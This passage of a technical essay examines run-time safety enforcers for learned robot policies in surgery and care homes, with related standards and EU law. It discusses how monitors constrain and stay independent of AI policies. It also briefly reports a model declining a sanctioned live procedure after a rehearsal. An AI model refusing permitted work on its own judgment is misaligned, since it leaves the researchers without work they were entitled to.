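In the first row, the floor correction changes nothing because the surgeon's push is level. The ceiling correction then turns the motion downwards, and nothing checks the floor again. In the second row, the floor correction removes the downward motion that was keeping the tip clear of the ceiling. The tip therefore crosses whichever plane is corrected for first. Planes that meet at a right angle or wider don't cause this problem, because a correction for one never pushes the tip towards the other.

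The analysis also exposed a timing problem. Kouskoulas and colleagues first proved the algorithm safe for a single plane, assuming that the software reacts instantly. The real software could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. A tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a 1 mm-wide slow zone before the software slowed it.

### What the repaired algorithm guarantees

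The repaired algorithm predicts the tip's path until the next control cycle. If the path would cross a plane, the software multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 that brings the tip to the plane but not past it. For example, if the tip is 0.05 mm from a plane and would move 0.2 mm towards it, the factor is 0.25. If the path would cross several planes, the software uses the smallest factor.

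Multiplying shortens the path without changing its direction, so a correction for one plane cannot push the tip towards another. In the wedge, the tip stops at once because it is already touching the ceiling and the push to the left would take it through. The disadvantage is that if the surgeon pushes even slightly into a plane while moving along it, the tip sticks instead of sliding.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that a tip that starts on the safe side of every plane stays there at every moment, however the surgeon pushes. The theorem covers any number of planes at any angles in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, which a laptop checked in 70 minutes. It depends on several assumptions about the robot:

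| The proof assumes that | It may not apply if |
|---|---|
| the software always reacts within a fixed time | another program delays it |
| the surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each cycle | the surgeon's hand jerks |
| the arm carries out each velocity accurately | the arm bends or lags |
| force and speed stay in a fixed proportion | the robot varies the proportion, as the real one did to allow both fast and fine work |
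| the software has the exact position of the tip relative to the planes | the navigation system is wrong or the patient's head shifts |

The theorem is about the algorithm, so the code could still contain mistakes. It also covers only the tip of the tool, not the shaft. A region bounded by flat planes in this way can't bend around a nerve, but the paper suggests that adding and removing planes as the tool moves would allow more complicated shapes.

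The design also sets the factor to zero when the tip is past a plane, because normal use should never take the tip there. The theorem does not cover this case. If the patient moved and left the tip on the wrong side, the robot could lock the tool in place when the surgeon tried to pull it back.

### When a learned policy holds the instrument

A surgeon who reaches a virtual fixture feels the resistance and changes course, but a learned policy may keep pushing. The policy also decides where to cut inside the permitted region, and boundaries do not constrain that choice.

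Learned policies can already carry out parts of an operation. The Greek edition of HuffPost reports in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* that SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins, completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal in all eight of its trials in 2025. The trials used animal organs outside the body. Success on one material may not carry over to another. In *SurgVIL* (2026), a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations completed a needle task in 19 of 20 attempts on a practice pad, none of 20 on pig liver and gallbladder, and one of 20 on chicken breast. Replacing half of the demonstrations with data from surgical videos raised the number of successes to 10 on the pig organs and 4 on the chicken breast.

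Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a learned policy on live rabbits. They trained it on 849 recordings they had made of surgeons removing the appendix from four rabbits with hand-held instruments. The policy then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, told the policy which stage of the operation it was in, and could take over at any time. The policy completed three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each, including the electrosurgical cut, which heats tissue by passing a high-frequency current through it.

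Ordinary software limits restricted what the policy could do:

- **Pressure on the abdominal wall.** Each instrument passes through a port in the wall and should pivot there. If the shaft moved more than 5 mm from the pivot point, the robot would abort. Under the policy's control it never moved more than 0.84 mm, and every larger deviation that day occurred while a person was steering.
- **Speed.** The controller limited the instruments to 50 mm/s, although the surgeons had moved at up to 110 mm/s in the demonstrations.
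- **Heat.** The current came on only if the policy's request passed a threshold, came twice in a row, and found the cutting jaw closed, the system armed and the operator's interlock set to allow it.

The conditions on the current correspond to an STL rule, "always (current on implies (jaw closed and armed and operator permits))", plus a requirement for two requests. The jaw was closed in all 108 readings taken while the policy had the current on. But the rule does not cover what is in the jaw, and none of the limits Yee and colleagues describe keeps the tip away from a particular organ.

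*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds that kind of limit to learned surgical policies. Like AEGIS, its filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), here to keep the tip out of spheres and cylinders that represent blood vessels or nerves. The filter predicts the robot's motion with a model learned from demonstrations. Because this model can be wrong, the filter widens the safety margin by the model's largest measured error and keeps the robot close to positions in the demonstrations, where the model should be most accurate.

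On a physical research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, a policy for picking up needles and gauze entered the forbidden zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none with it. Simulations covered four tasks and two zone shapes. With the filter on, a policy trained by trial and error never entered a zone, but one trained by imitation still did in up to 18% of runs. In the needle-picking task, the imitation policy succeeded in 99% of runs if violations were ignored, but with the filter on it picked up the needle without a violation in only 12%.

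The team proved that a robot that starts outside the zone stays outside if the model's error stays below a bound. That bound is the largest error seen in test runs, and a later run may exceed it. The filter must also find a command that satisfies both constraints, which may be impossible if a forbidden zone lies across every demonstrated path. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) expresses the same reservation about run-time filters in general and builds the limit into training instead.

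### Tissue that moves and stops that do harm

In all of SSP's tests, someone placed the forbidden zones by hand and the zones stayed still. Bone suits this approach because it keeps its shape, and the Mako can track it with markers if the leg moves. The FDA's statement accordingly limits the knee system to operations where the surgeon can match rigid bone to the CT model.

Soft tissue moves when the patient breathes and when the surgeon pulls or cuts it. If a plan leaves a 2 mm margin around a blood vessel and the vessel then shifts by 5 mm, the software protects the vessel's old position. Engineers can include regular movement in the safety proof. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* describes a controller for operations on a beating heart, with a proof that the tool stays within an allowed distance of the heart. When movement is irregular, the software has to update the boundary from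 camera images. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* generates boundaries during the operation with a neural network that detects and locates structures in three dimensions. The boundary is then only as reliable as the network, as with the rule about hot drinks and children. Hu, Guan and colleagues also plan to find their zones from camera images.

An enforcer can't rely on stopping the robot either. In October 2026, an AI agent controlled a motorised rig that injected a gene therapy into a mouse's brain. According to NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation*, the rig's software blocked a move to 34 mm on an axis only 30 mm long, after manual adjustments had put the controller out of sync with the rig. The needle stayed at its reference point, so the block did no harm. Halfway through the injection, the same block would have left the needle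 in the brain. Anthropic's Opus 5, another model the team tried, completed a rehearsal but declined to perform the live procedure because of this risk.

The right fallback depends on the stage of the operation. Before the instrument touches anything, it can hold still or withdraw. If it is cutting with electric current, the robot should switch off the current first. If the jaws are holding a blood vessel, opening them could cause bleeding, while holding them rigidly could tear tissue as the patient breathes. The enforcer therefore has to identify the stage correctly. In the rabbit operations, the software meant to do this from video matched the surgeon's judgment in only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon identified the stage manually.

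The surgeon was the real fallback in the rabbit operations. In the fourth animal, one of the robot's arms started in an awkward position, and the software that enforces the joint limits stopped it before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon finished the operation, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation. A robot operating without a surgeon in the room would need another way to finish the operation.

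### What medical device standards ask for

ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer has to identify what could go wrong, estimate and evaluate each risk, reduce those that are unacceptable, and judge whether the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor whether the safety measures are effective.

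Under ISO 14971, a virtual fixture is a risk control measure. The manufacturer has to verify that it works and check whether it creates new hazards, such as a tool that locks inside the patient. Kouskoulas and Platzer told Medical Xpress (2013) that formal proofs could change how regulators evaluate devices. The standard does not require such a proof, but a manufacturer could use one as evidence that the algorithm will not let the tool tip cross a plane. Estimating how often a surgeon registers the bone badly would still take tests and clinical data.

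In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning but adds no requirements to it (ISO, 2026). The final draft recommends a risk team that includes people who understand machine learning, software validation and the clinical work (ISO, 2026). It also advises manufacturers to decide what performance is acceptable before they test the model, so that the results cannot influence that decision. An annex covers devices with some autonomy.

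The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which may leave out many of the policies that most need it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually contains a large language model. The rabbit policy may also be excluded, because it is a diffusion model, which produces movements by the same method many image generators use, and the draft's list of definitions does not define generative AI. ISO 14971 still applies to such devices, but their manufacturers have less guidance on how to follow it.

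Surgical robots also have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023. IEC (2026) has drafted a revision. It covers "basic safety", meaning freedom from unacceptable physical hazards, and "essential performance", meaning clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Essential performance matters for an enforcer because a robot that stops at the wrong moment may lose a function the patient depends on. Standards for particular instruments also apply, so a robot like the one in the rabbit study would have to meet the standard for high-frequency surgical equipment.

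### When a care robot is a medical device

These standards cover a care robot only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it for. Both the European Union and the United States define medical devices to include products meant to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. EU law also expressly includes products meant to monitor disease or compensate for a disability.

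A robot that only carries meals and linen would not normally qualify as a medical device. The rehabilitation robot with the SLEEC rules probably would, since it leads a training programme for patients with diabetes and responds to their glucose levels. The ALMI robot, which helps someone cook pasta, is harder to classify. Its maker could sell it as a kitchen aid, but promoting the same machine as compensating for a cognitive or physical impairment could make it a medical device in the EU.

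The narrower standard for rehabilitation robots, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots that physically interact with an impaired patient to restore, assess or support movement, such as a powered frame that moves a patient's legs. The robot with the SLEEC rules shows exercises on a screen and counts repetitions with a camera, so it would probably fall outside this standard even if it were a medical device. If it held the patient's arm and guided the exercise, the standard would probably apply.

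## What functional safety standards would ask of an enforcer

A robot that only carries linen around a care home would not normally count as a medical device, so its maker would turn to machinery standards. Those standards treat an enforcer as equipment that can wear out, freeze or contain a programming mistake. Such faults are the concern of functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly.

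*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes IEC 61508 as a basic standard for all kinds of industry that covers hardware and software, sets out a safety lifecycle and treats failure probabilistically. ISO 13849-1 applies similar methods to machinery.

An invented robot for the care home shows what the two standards involve. It weighs 60 kg, drives on wheels and lifts linen with an arm, and a VLA chooses its movements. Its enforcer consists of a laser scanner, a small computer and relays that cut the power to the motors, after which springs press the brakes shut. Anything the scanner detects that is not on the floor plan counts as a person, and the rule is

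always (person within 1 m implies eventually[0, 0.5] stopped)

### From a hazard to a required level

Both standards begin with the hazards. This robot could knock a resident over, trap someone against a wall or hit them with its arm. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, summarises the order in which IEC 61508 deals with such hazards. The maker first tries to make the machine safe by design, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally tells the user about the remaining risks. An enforcer is a protective device, so the maker should first consider whether a lighter or slower robot would do the job.

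ISO 13849-1 then derives a required performance level from how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If the injury is serious and exposure is frequent, the result is PL d if people can usually get out of the way and PL e if they rarely can. A warehouse worker can step aside from a slow robot, but a resident with a walking frame often can't, and a fall may break a hip. The same robot could therefore need PL d in the warehouse and PL e in the care home.

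Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. IEC 61508 has its own scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between them in non-stop use | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
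| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

PL d means a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the enforcer unable to stop the robot. A fault that cuts the power by mistake is only a nuisance in a corridor but could be dangerous during surgery.

If 10,000 robots each work 12 hours a day and their enforcers only just reach PL d, an enforcer in the fleet fails dangerously about every eight days.

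### Two channels and automatic checks

Suppose the scanner, computer and relay, which together form a channel, fail dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours. One such channel alone reaches only PL b, so designers usually add a second that can stop the robot by itself. The next table is calculated for a service life of 20 years, assuming that 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example because the cabinet overheats.

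| Design | Dangerous failures per million hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.8 | b |
| Two channels, no checks | 1.4 | c |
| Two channels, with checks that find 90% of faults and stop the robot | 0.3 | d |

Without checks, each channel has a 49% chance of failing within the 20 years, and the chance that both fail is 24%. That averages 1.35 failures per million hours over the 175,200 hours, and shared failures add slightly to this rate.

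With checks, only a tenth of faults stay hidden, and the chance that a given channel has a hidden fault, averaged over the 20 years, is about 3.3%. If the other channel also fails, the robot has no protection. Either channel could have the hidden fault, so the robot loses protection at a rate of 2 × 0.033 × 3.8, or 0.25 per million hours. Shared failures raise this to about 0.3. The second channel therefore reduces the risk much less without the checks.

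ISO 13849-1 calls a design of this kind Category 3, meaning that no single fault may disable the safety function. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype aimed at Category 3 and PL d that uses two inexpensive processors working in parallel, so the hardware for a two-channel enforcer need not cost much. But two copies of the same processor only guard against one of them breaking. If both run the same program, an error in that program affects both at the same time.

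### Deadlines and design errors

The rule gives the care home robot half a second to stop, and the enforcer must meet that limit every time. Research papers usually report average times or the longest time measured in a test. SLEEC@run.time, for example, delivered every order within 104 milliseconds, but a busier computer might take longer. With a safety controller, engineers can work out in advance the longest time its software could take to run. The controller also has a watchdog, a separate timer that cuts the power if the computer does not signal it on time.

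The standards handle design errors differently from worn parts. A relay fails at random, but a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and only a change to the design removes it. Engineers cannot give a meaningful failure rate for a mistake they have not found, so IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1 regulate how they work. Engineers must write down the requirements, trace tests back to each one, hold reviews, and control every later change. IEC 61508 also requires an assessment by people independent of the project.

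IEC 61508 lists formal methods, which include mathematical proof, among its techniques for specifying software and recommends them most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. But a proof about an algorithm does not cover the program that implements it, the compiler or the operating system, so a maker who wanted to sell SafeDec as a safety function would probably have to rewrite its rule checker for a safety controller.

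Change control also limits how easily written rules can be updated. Changing a distance from 1.0 m to 1.5 m takes one edit, but in a certified enforcer someone has to assess its effect and repeat the relevant tests. ISO 13849-1 has separate requirements for settings that staff may adjust. The maker can have a whole range assessed beforehand, say 1.0 to 3.0 m, and make the software reject anything outside it. An owner could then change the distance within that range without another assessment, but a new formula would still need one.

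### What running without failure can prove

With hard masking, SafeDec had no rule violations in any of the 200 simulated episodes of each test. If the true chance of a violation is p per episode, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent episodes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1.5%. Each test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the robot breaks a rule in fewer than 1.5% of episodes. If an episode lasts three minutes, a rate of up to 1.5% could still mean an average of one violation every 3.3 hours.

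The same calculation works for hours of operation. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour, again at 95% confidence.

| Record without a dangerous failure | Highest rate still possible | Level it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 hours | 46 per million hours | a |
| 3 million hours | 1 per million hours | just reaches d |
| 30 million hours | 0.1 per million hours | just reaches e |

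The first row uses Agility's figure for the total hours its robots have worked so far. The row is hypothetical because the company has not said that those hours were free of dangerous failures. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years to reach the three million hours in the second row, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and after a substantial change to the software, the earlier hours may no longer count as evidence.

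Manufacturers therefore calculate PL d from the failure rates of relays, processors and other parts, as in the calculation for two channels, rather than establishing it by running the finished machine. Suppliers know these rates from the large numbers of parts in use.

### When every part works as designed

The calculation covers only equipment failures. Suppose the robot's scanner sits 20 cm above the floor and a resident has fallen with one arm stretched out. The beam passes over the arm, so the enforcer detects nothing within 1 m of the robot, and the robot may drive over the resident's hand. This accident would not count against the enforcer's performance level because every part worked as designed.

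The car industry has a standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a system that has no fault but whose sensors, software or specification are inadequate for the situation, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then redesign the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road trials. A companion document on AI in cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers the evidence needed to argue that the whole system is safe. Neither applies to a robot in a care home, but its maker could use the same method. The maker would list a fallen resident as a known hazardous scenario, and one remedy would be a second scanner near the floor.

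A learned recogniser makes this kind of evidence much harder to get. If the robot used a camera instead of the scanner and met 30 people an hour, it could overlook only one person in 30 million to stay within one miss per million hours. Testing would need 90 million encounters without a miss to demonstrate this. After a more realistic test of 10,000 encounters without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or one person every 111 hours.

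Using two different sensors would help. If each missed one person in 5,500 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 30 million encounters. But a person who is hard for one sensor to detect, such as someone lying under a blanket, is often hard for the other to detect too.

TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged as *Artificial intelligence*, gives some advice on testing. Engineers can check a stopping function by repeating the stop many times on site. A function that detects people needs a large database of test cases, and its size should depend on the target failure rate and the required confidence. The report also suggests including rare but serious events more often than they really occur. Such a test finds more weaknesses, but engineers have to convert its miss rate into the rate to expect in use. Any estimate also assumes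 that the test cases resemble the place where the robot will work.

A failure rate is even less suited to describing errors in the rule itself. If the robot pushes a laundry cart that extends 60 cm in front of the scanner, 1 m may be too short a distance to stop in, even if the enforcer applies that limit with the reliability PL d requires.

### A policy that depends on its enforcer

How often the enforcer has to act also affects the risk. In SafeDec's tests, the unmodified policies broke the rules in 16 to 32% of episodes. With three-minute episodes, a policy at 25% would break the rule five times an hour without an enforcer. Suppose its enforcer has a dangerous failure rate of one in two million hours, which is within PL d. Once the enforcer fails, the policy would break the rule about 12 minutes later on average. The robot would therefore break the rule about once in two million hours,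 with all its protection coming from the enforcer.

A better policy might try to break the rule only once in ten years. If staff test the enforcer every month, a failure lasts half a month on average before they find it, so the enforcer is out of action 0.018% of the time. An attempt would coincide with a broken enforcer about once in 480 million hours, so the same enforcer would give 240 times as much protection.

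Under ISO 13849-1, the required level may drop by one, from PL e to PL d in the care home, if the maker can show that the hazardous event is unlikely. To show that the policy makes fewer than one hazardous attempt in ten years, the maker would need about 263,000 hours of operation without an intervention. That would take 300 robots about five weeks of non-stop running, which is feasible for a company with a large fleet. The result would hold only for that version of the policy and for similar buildings.

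### Where a checker belongs in TR 5469

TR 5469 exists because the established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid its use. The report covers AI used inside a safety function, AI that controls a machine guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI used to develop a safety function.

TR 5469 also divides AI components into classes by how far engineers can check them. Engineers can develop and review Class I components under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards cover part of the work, and additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report came out. According to the report, a deep learning model probably belongs to Class II or III, even if the software libraries that run it belong to Class I.

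Usage levels from A to D describe how directly the AI affects safety. The table applies them to components from the earlier cases.

| Component | Role under TR 5469 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A program that compares a scanner reading with a fixed distance | Conventional function guarding an AI-controlled machine | Existing standards apply in full |
| The vision-language model that picks out the obstacle for AEGIS | AI that makes decisions inside the safety function (Level A1) | Needs extra evidence, and in Class III no known evidence is sufficient |
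| A language model that drafts a formula before the robot goes into use | AI used in development (Level B) | Same classes apply, so engineers have to verify the formula |
| The policy, if the safety argument relies on it rarely breaking the rule | AI with an indirect effect on safety (Level C) | Same classes apply |
| The policy, if the enforcer is separate and can cope with anything it does | AI with no effect on the safety function (Level D) | Existing standards apply, and the policy may go on learning in use |

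The difference between the last two rows matters commercially. A maker who claims a lower required level because the policy behaves well moves the policy from Level D to Level C. The policy then needs its own evidence, and the table in TR 5469 allows it to be trained only before use. Without that claim, the maker can retrain the policy every week, but the enforcer has to meet the full requirement.

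A vision-based checker needs more evidence than a deterministic one. Engineers can verify AEGIS's barrier calculation by existing methods because it is ordinary mathematics, but they can't verify the vision model that identifies the obstacle in the same way. The whole safety function therefore needs the additional evidence. Mantis's MR-1 avoids much of this difficulty because it responds to any moving object.

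TR 5469 lists several designs for making a system with AI safer, including a conventional back-up controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and limits on the AI's output. On moving machines, engineers can set these limits with barrier functions. TR 5469 warns that crude limits can restrict the AI so much that the machine only follows the limiter and the AI brings no benefit. If the monitor is a learned model, the maker has to justify how independent the monitor is of the policy.

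Whether safety functions should contain AI at all is debatable. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that people would now ask why a company took the risk of using it. In future, a company might have to explain why it did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. In the case of the fallen resident, a camera with a good recogniser might see the arm that the scanner misses. A sensible compromise is to let the camera trigger additional stops but never override the scanner's.

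### The successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 sets no requirements, but the TS 22440 series is meant to set them. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 worked examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, states that engineers are to use part 1 with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. BSI, the British standards body, says that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series and will also consider how security threats can affect safety.

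All three parts became committee drafts, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text, in February 2026, according to ISO's bulletin for March 2026. Voting and comments on part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project entry. ISO's bulletin for August 2026 lists no part of the series among the committee drafts registered in July. So in the summer of 2026, a maker who wanted to put a learned recogniser inside a safety function still had no finished international requirements to certify it against.

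### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation already has a standard practice for enforcers. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, explains how an aircraft can use a function that nobody can fully verify, which the standard calls the complex function. As in Simplex, the safety argument depends on simpler parts around that function, which engineers develop as carefully as the hazard requires. The complex function corresponds to Level D in TR 5469.

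The best-known example of the pattern, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is older than the standard. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with it in 2014. The system takes control if the pilot is about to fly into the ground, which can happen when the pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn or is concentrating on a target. In this example, the pilot corresponds to the complex function.

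| Part | What the developer has to show | Ground collision avoidance | Care home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It detects the danger early enough for the recovery to work, with all delays included | Compares the path of a recovery starting now with a stored terrain map | Compares the scanner's readings with the stopping distance |
| Switch | It hands over control whenever the monitor requires it, and the complex function cannot prevent this | Gives the autopilot control | Relays between the VLA's computer and the motors |
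| Recovery function | It keeps the machine within its limits from every state in which it may have to take over | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g | Brakes hold on the steepest ramp with a full load |

The monitor also needs its own source of data, so the care home robot should not take its distances from the VLA's camera software.

The designers of the F-16 system gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing crashes comes last because a system that pulled up at the wrong moment could cause one, and because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the designers put transparency ahead of soundness,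 which is reasonable if people can turn the enforcer off. Care staff could also bypass a robot's enforcer if it stopped the robot at every doorway.

The aircraft has two advantages over a robot in a home. The terrain doesn't move, and engineers can map it beforehand. Pulling up is also the right response almost everywhere, but the care home robot may have to stop in one place and move out of the way in another.

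*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) draws on TR 5469 and applies the pattern to a heavy wheeled robot. The first of two safety layers switches from the learned controller to one with guaranteed stability if disturbances push the robot's performance past a set limit. The second monitors the robot under both controllers and shuts it down if even the stable controller cannot handle the disturbances.

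The switch in that system is latched, so the learned controller does not regain control as soon as the robot recovers. The F-16 does hand control back to the pilot after a recovery, but the pilot can learn from the intervention. A learned policy in the same situation will probably make the same choice again, so on a robot it may be better to keep the simpler controller in charge until someone has investigated the cause.

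### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects each hazard to a claim, and each claim to the tests, calculations or proofs that support it. A proof about an enforcer can therefore go in the safety case alongside the evidence for the proof's assumptions. The care home robot's safety case would need at least the following items.

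| Item | Evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Buildings, floors, loads and people the robot is meant for, and foreseeable misuse | "For indoor use" |
| Hazards and required levels | A list of hazards, with the reasons for each judgement about severity, exposure and avoidance | A level copied from a similar robot in a warehouse |
| The rule | A link from each hazard to a formula, a check for contradictions, and example runs that care staff have judged | A formula that engineers find plausible |
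| Detection | Miss rates for people as they appear on site, including those lying down or under a blanket, with the number of tests and the confidence | Average accuracy on a public data set |
| Prediction | Measured stopping distances with a full load, worn brakes and a wet floor, plus a margin | The motion model from the simulator |
| Logic | A proof or exhaustive check, with a test or monitor for every assumption | A proof about an algorithm that the program may not follow exactly |
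| Hardware | Failure rates of the parts, the two-channel calculation, and tests with deliberately broken parts | 200 episodes without a violation |
| Response time | The longest possible time from detection to standstill | The average time |
| Software development | Requirements, reviews, test records and an independent assessment | A long record of use with an earlier version |
| Separation | Proof that every motor command passes through the enforcer and that the policy cannot alter it | Two programs on one computer without further protection |
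| Fallback | Tests of the stop from every speed, slope and arm position in which it may occur, and proof that the robot can stay there safely | A successful stop on an empty, level floor |
| Policy's behaviour | A record of how often the enforcer steps in, if the argument relies on this being rare | The policy's success rate at its tasks |
| Changes | A list of which tests to repeat after a new policy, rule, sensor or building | A statement that the update improves performance |
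| Operation | Reports of incidents, near misses and bypassed enforcers, and a named person who can withdraw the robot from use | A telephone number for complaints |

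## What the law requires before such a robot is sold

A maker who wants to sell the care home robot in the European Union must by law document much of what goes into a safety case. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It does not rely on the word "robot", as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, but its definition of machinery (linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system) covers most robots. It exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which would include many of the prototypes in the earlier cases.

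The maker assesses the risks and designs the robot to meet the safety requirements in Annex III. It then compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The file contains the risk assessment, the test reports and, where authorities need it to check compliance, the source code or logic of the safety software. If sensor data control the robot's safety functions, the file also describes the system's limitations and how the maker tested it. The maker keeps the file and the declaration for at least ten years.

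For most machines, the maker does this alone. For the categories listed in Annex I, the maker may need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

### When an outside body must assess the enforcer

Part A of Annex I covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the same kind of system when a maker builds it into a machine. A notified body must always assess these, but for a built-in system it assesses only that system, not the whole robot. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions. Makers may assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised (officially recognised) technical standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise a notified body must assess these products too, as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft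 MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm.

The route therefore depends on how the enforcer works and on whether its maker sells it separately.

| Enforcer | Sold as a separate product | Built into the robot by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to scanner distances | Part B: notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything | Apparently not listed, so the maker assesses the robot itself |
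| Vision model that goes on learning | Part A: notified body | Part A: notified body for that system |
| Vision model frozen before sale | Disputed; if not Part A, then Part B as a device that detects people | Disputed; if not Part A, the maker assesses the robot itself |

In the first row, the learned policy beneath the checker makes no difference as long as the policy performs no safety function. If the maker relied on the policy itself to keep the robot away from people, the policy would be performing a safety function, and the question about Part A would then apply to it too.

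The notified body can examine one sample of the design, audit the maker's whole quality system, or check every robot. Only the first two are practical for a robot made in large numbers.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most learned recognisers are frozen, meaning their weights stop changing when training ends. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such models can still count as self-evolving, because the term refers to a system's ability to adapt to new inputs, not to when it learned. Intertek sells assessments, so this broader reading would bring it work. *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke, takes the opposite view and excludes systems that have finished training or can neither learn nor develop.

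The wording favours the narrow reading. Part A mentions both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the first property would add almost nothing. Annex III also requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which makes most sense for a machine that changes after sale.

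The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. Mahler cites the recital that justifies stricter treatment, which refers to dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen recogniser depends on its training data and is as opaque as one still learning. One ground for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Freezing the weights does not remove that uncertainty, because it does not measure how often the model overlooks a person lying under a blanket.

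The dispute matters less for a camera sold separately, because Part B requires a notified body to assess it either way until suitable standards exist. It matters most for a robot maker that builds its own vision system. If that maker relies on the narrow reading and is wrong, it will have sold robots without the required assessment and may have to recall them.

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the Commission's expert group approved the first chapters, including one on the safety of control systems, on 5 November 2026. Such guides influence authorities but do not bind courts, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the term means.

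### What a safety function may learn

Annex III does not forbid learning in a safety function, but it requires the maker to set the function's limits in the risk assessment. It also forbids the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, including during any learning phase, where the change could create a hazard.

The care home robot might learn that residents usually step aside, and shorten its stopping distance from 1.0 m to 0.6 m to finish its rounds faster. The maker must design the robot so that this cannot happen. The robot may still learn to start braking earlier on a slippery floor, as long as this creates no new danger, such as stopping suddenly in front of someone walking behind it. A fixed formula with a protected minimum distance is a simple way to meet this requirement.

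A control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", even where learning affects only the policy and not the safety function. The movement space corresponds to SafeDec's "stay inside" rule, so an assessor could read in a formal specification exactly what the maker has defined. The task is harder to define because, as Mahler observes, users often decide what a robot does and where, and both change frequently. A usable definition needs to be specific, such as "carry linen on the ground floor", because "help around the house" excludes almost nothing.

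People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do and why. An enforcer can report which rule stopped the robot, such as a rule to stop when someone is within 1 m. A reliable reason is much harder to get from a learned policy.

### Records of safety decisions

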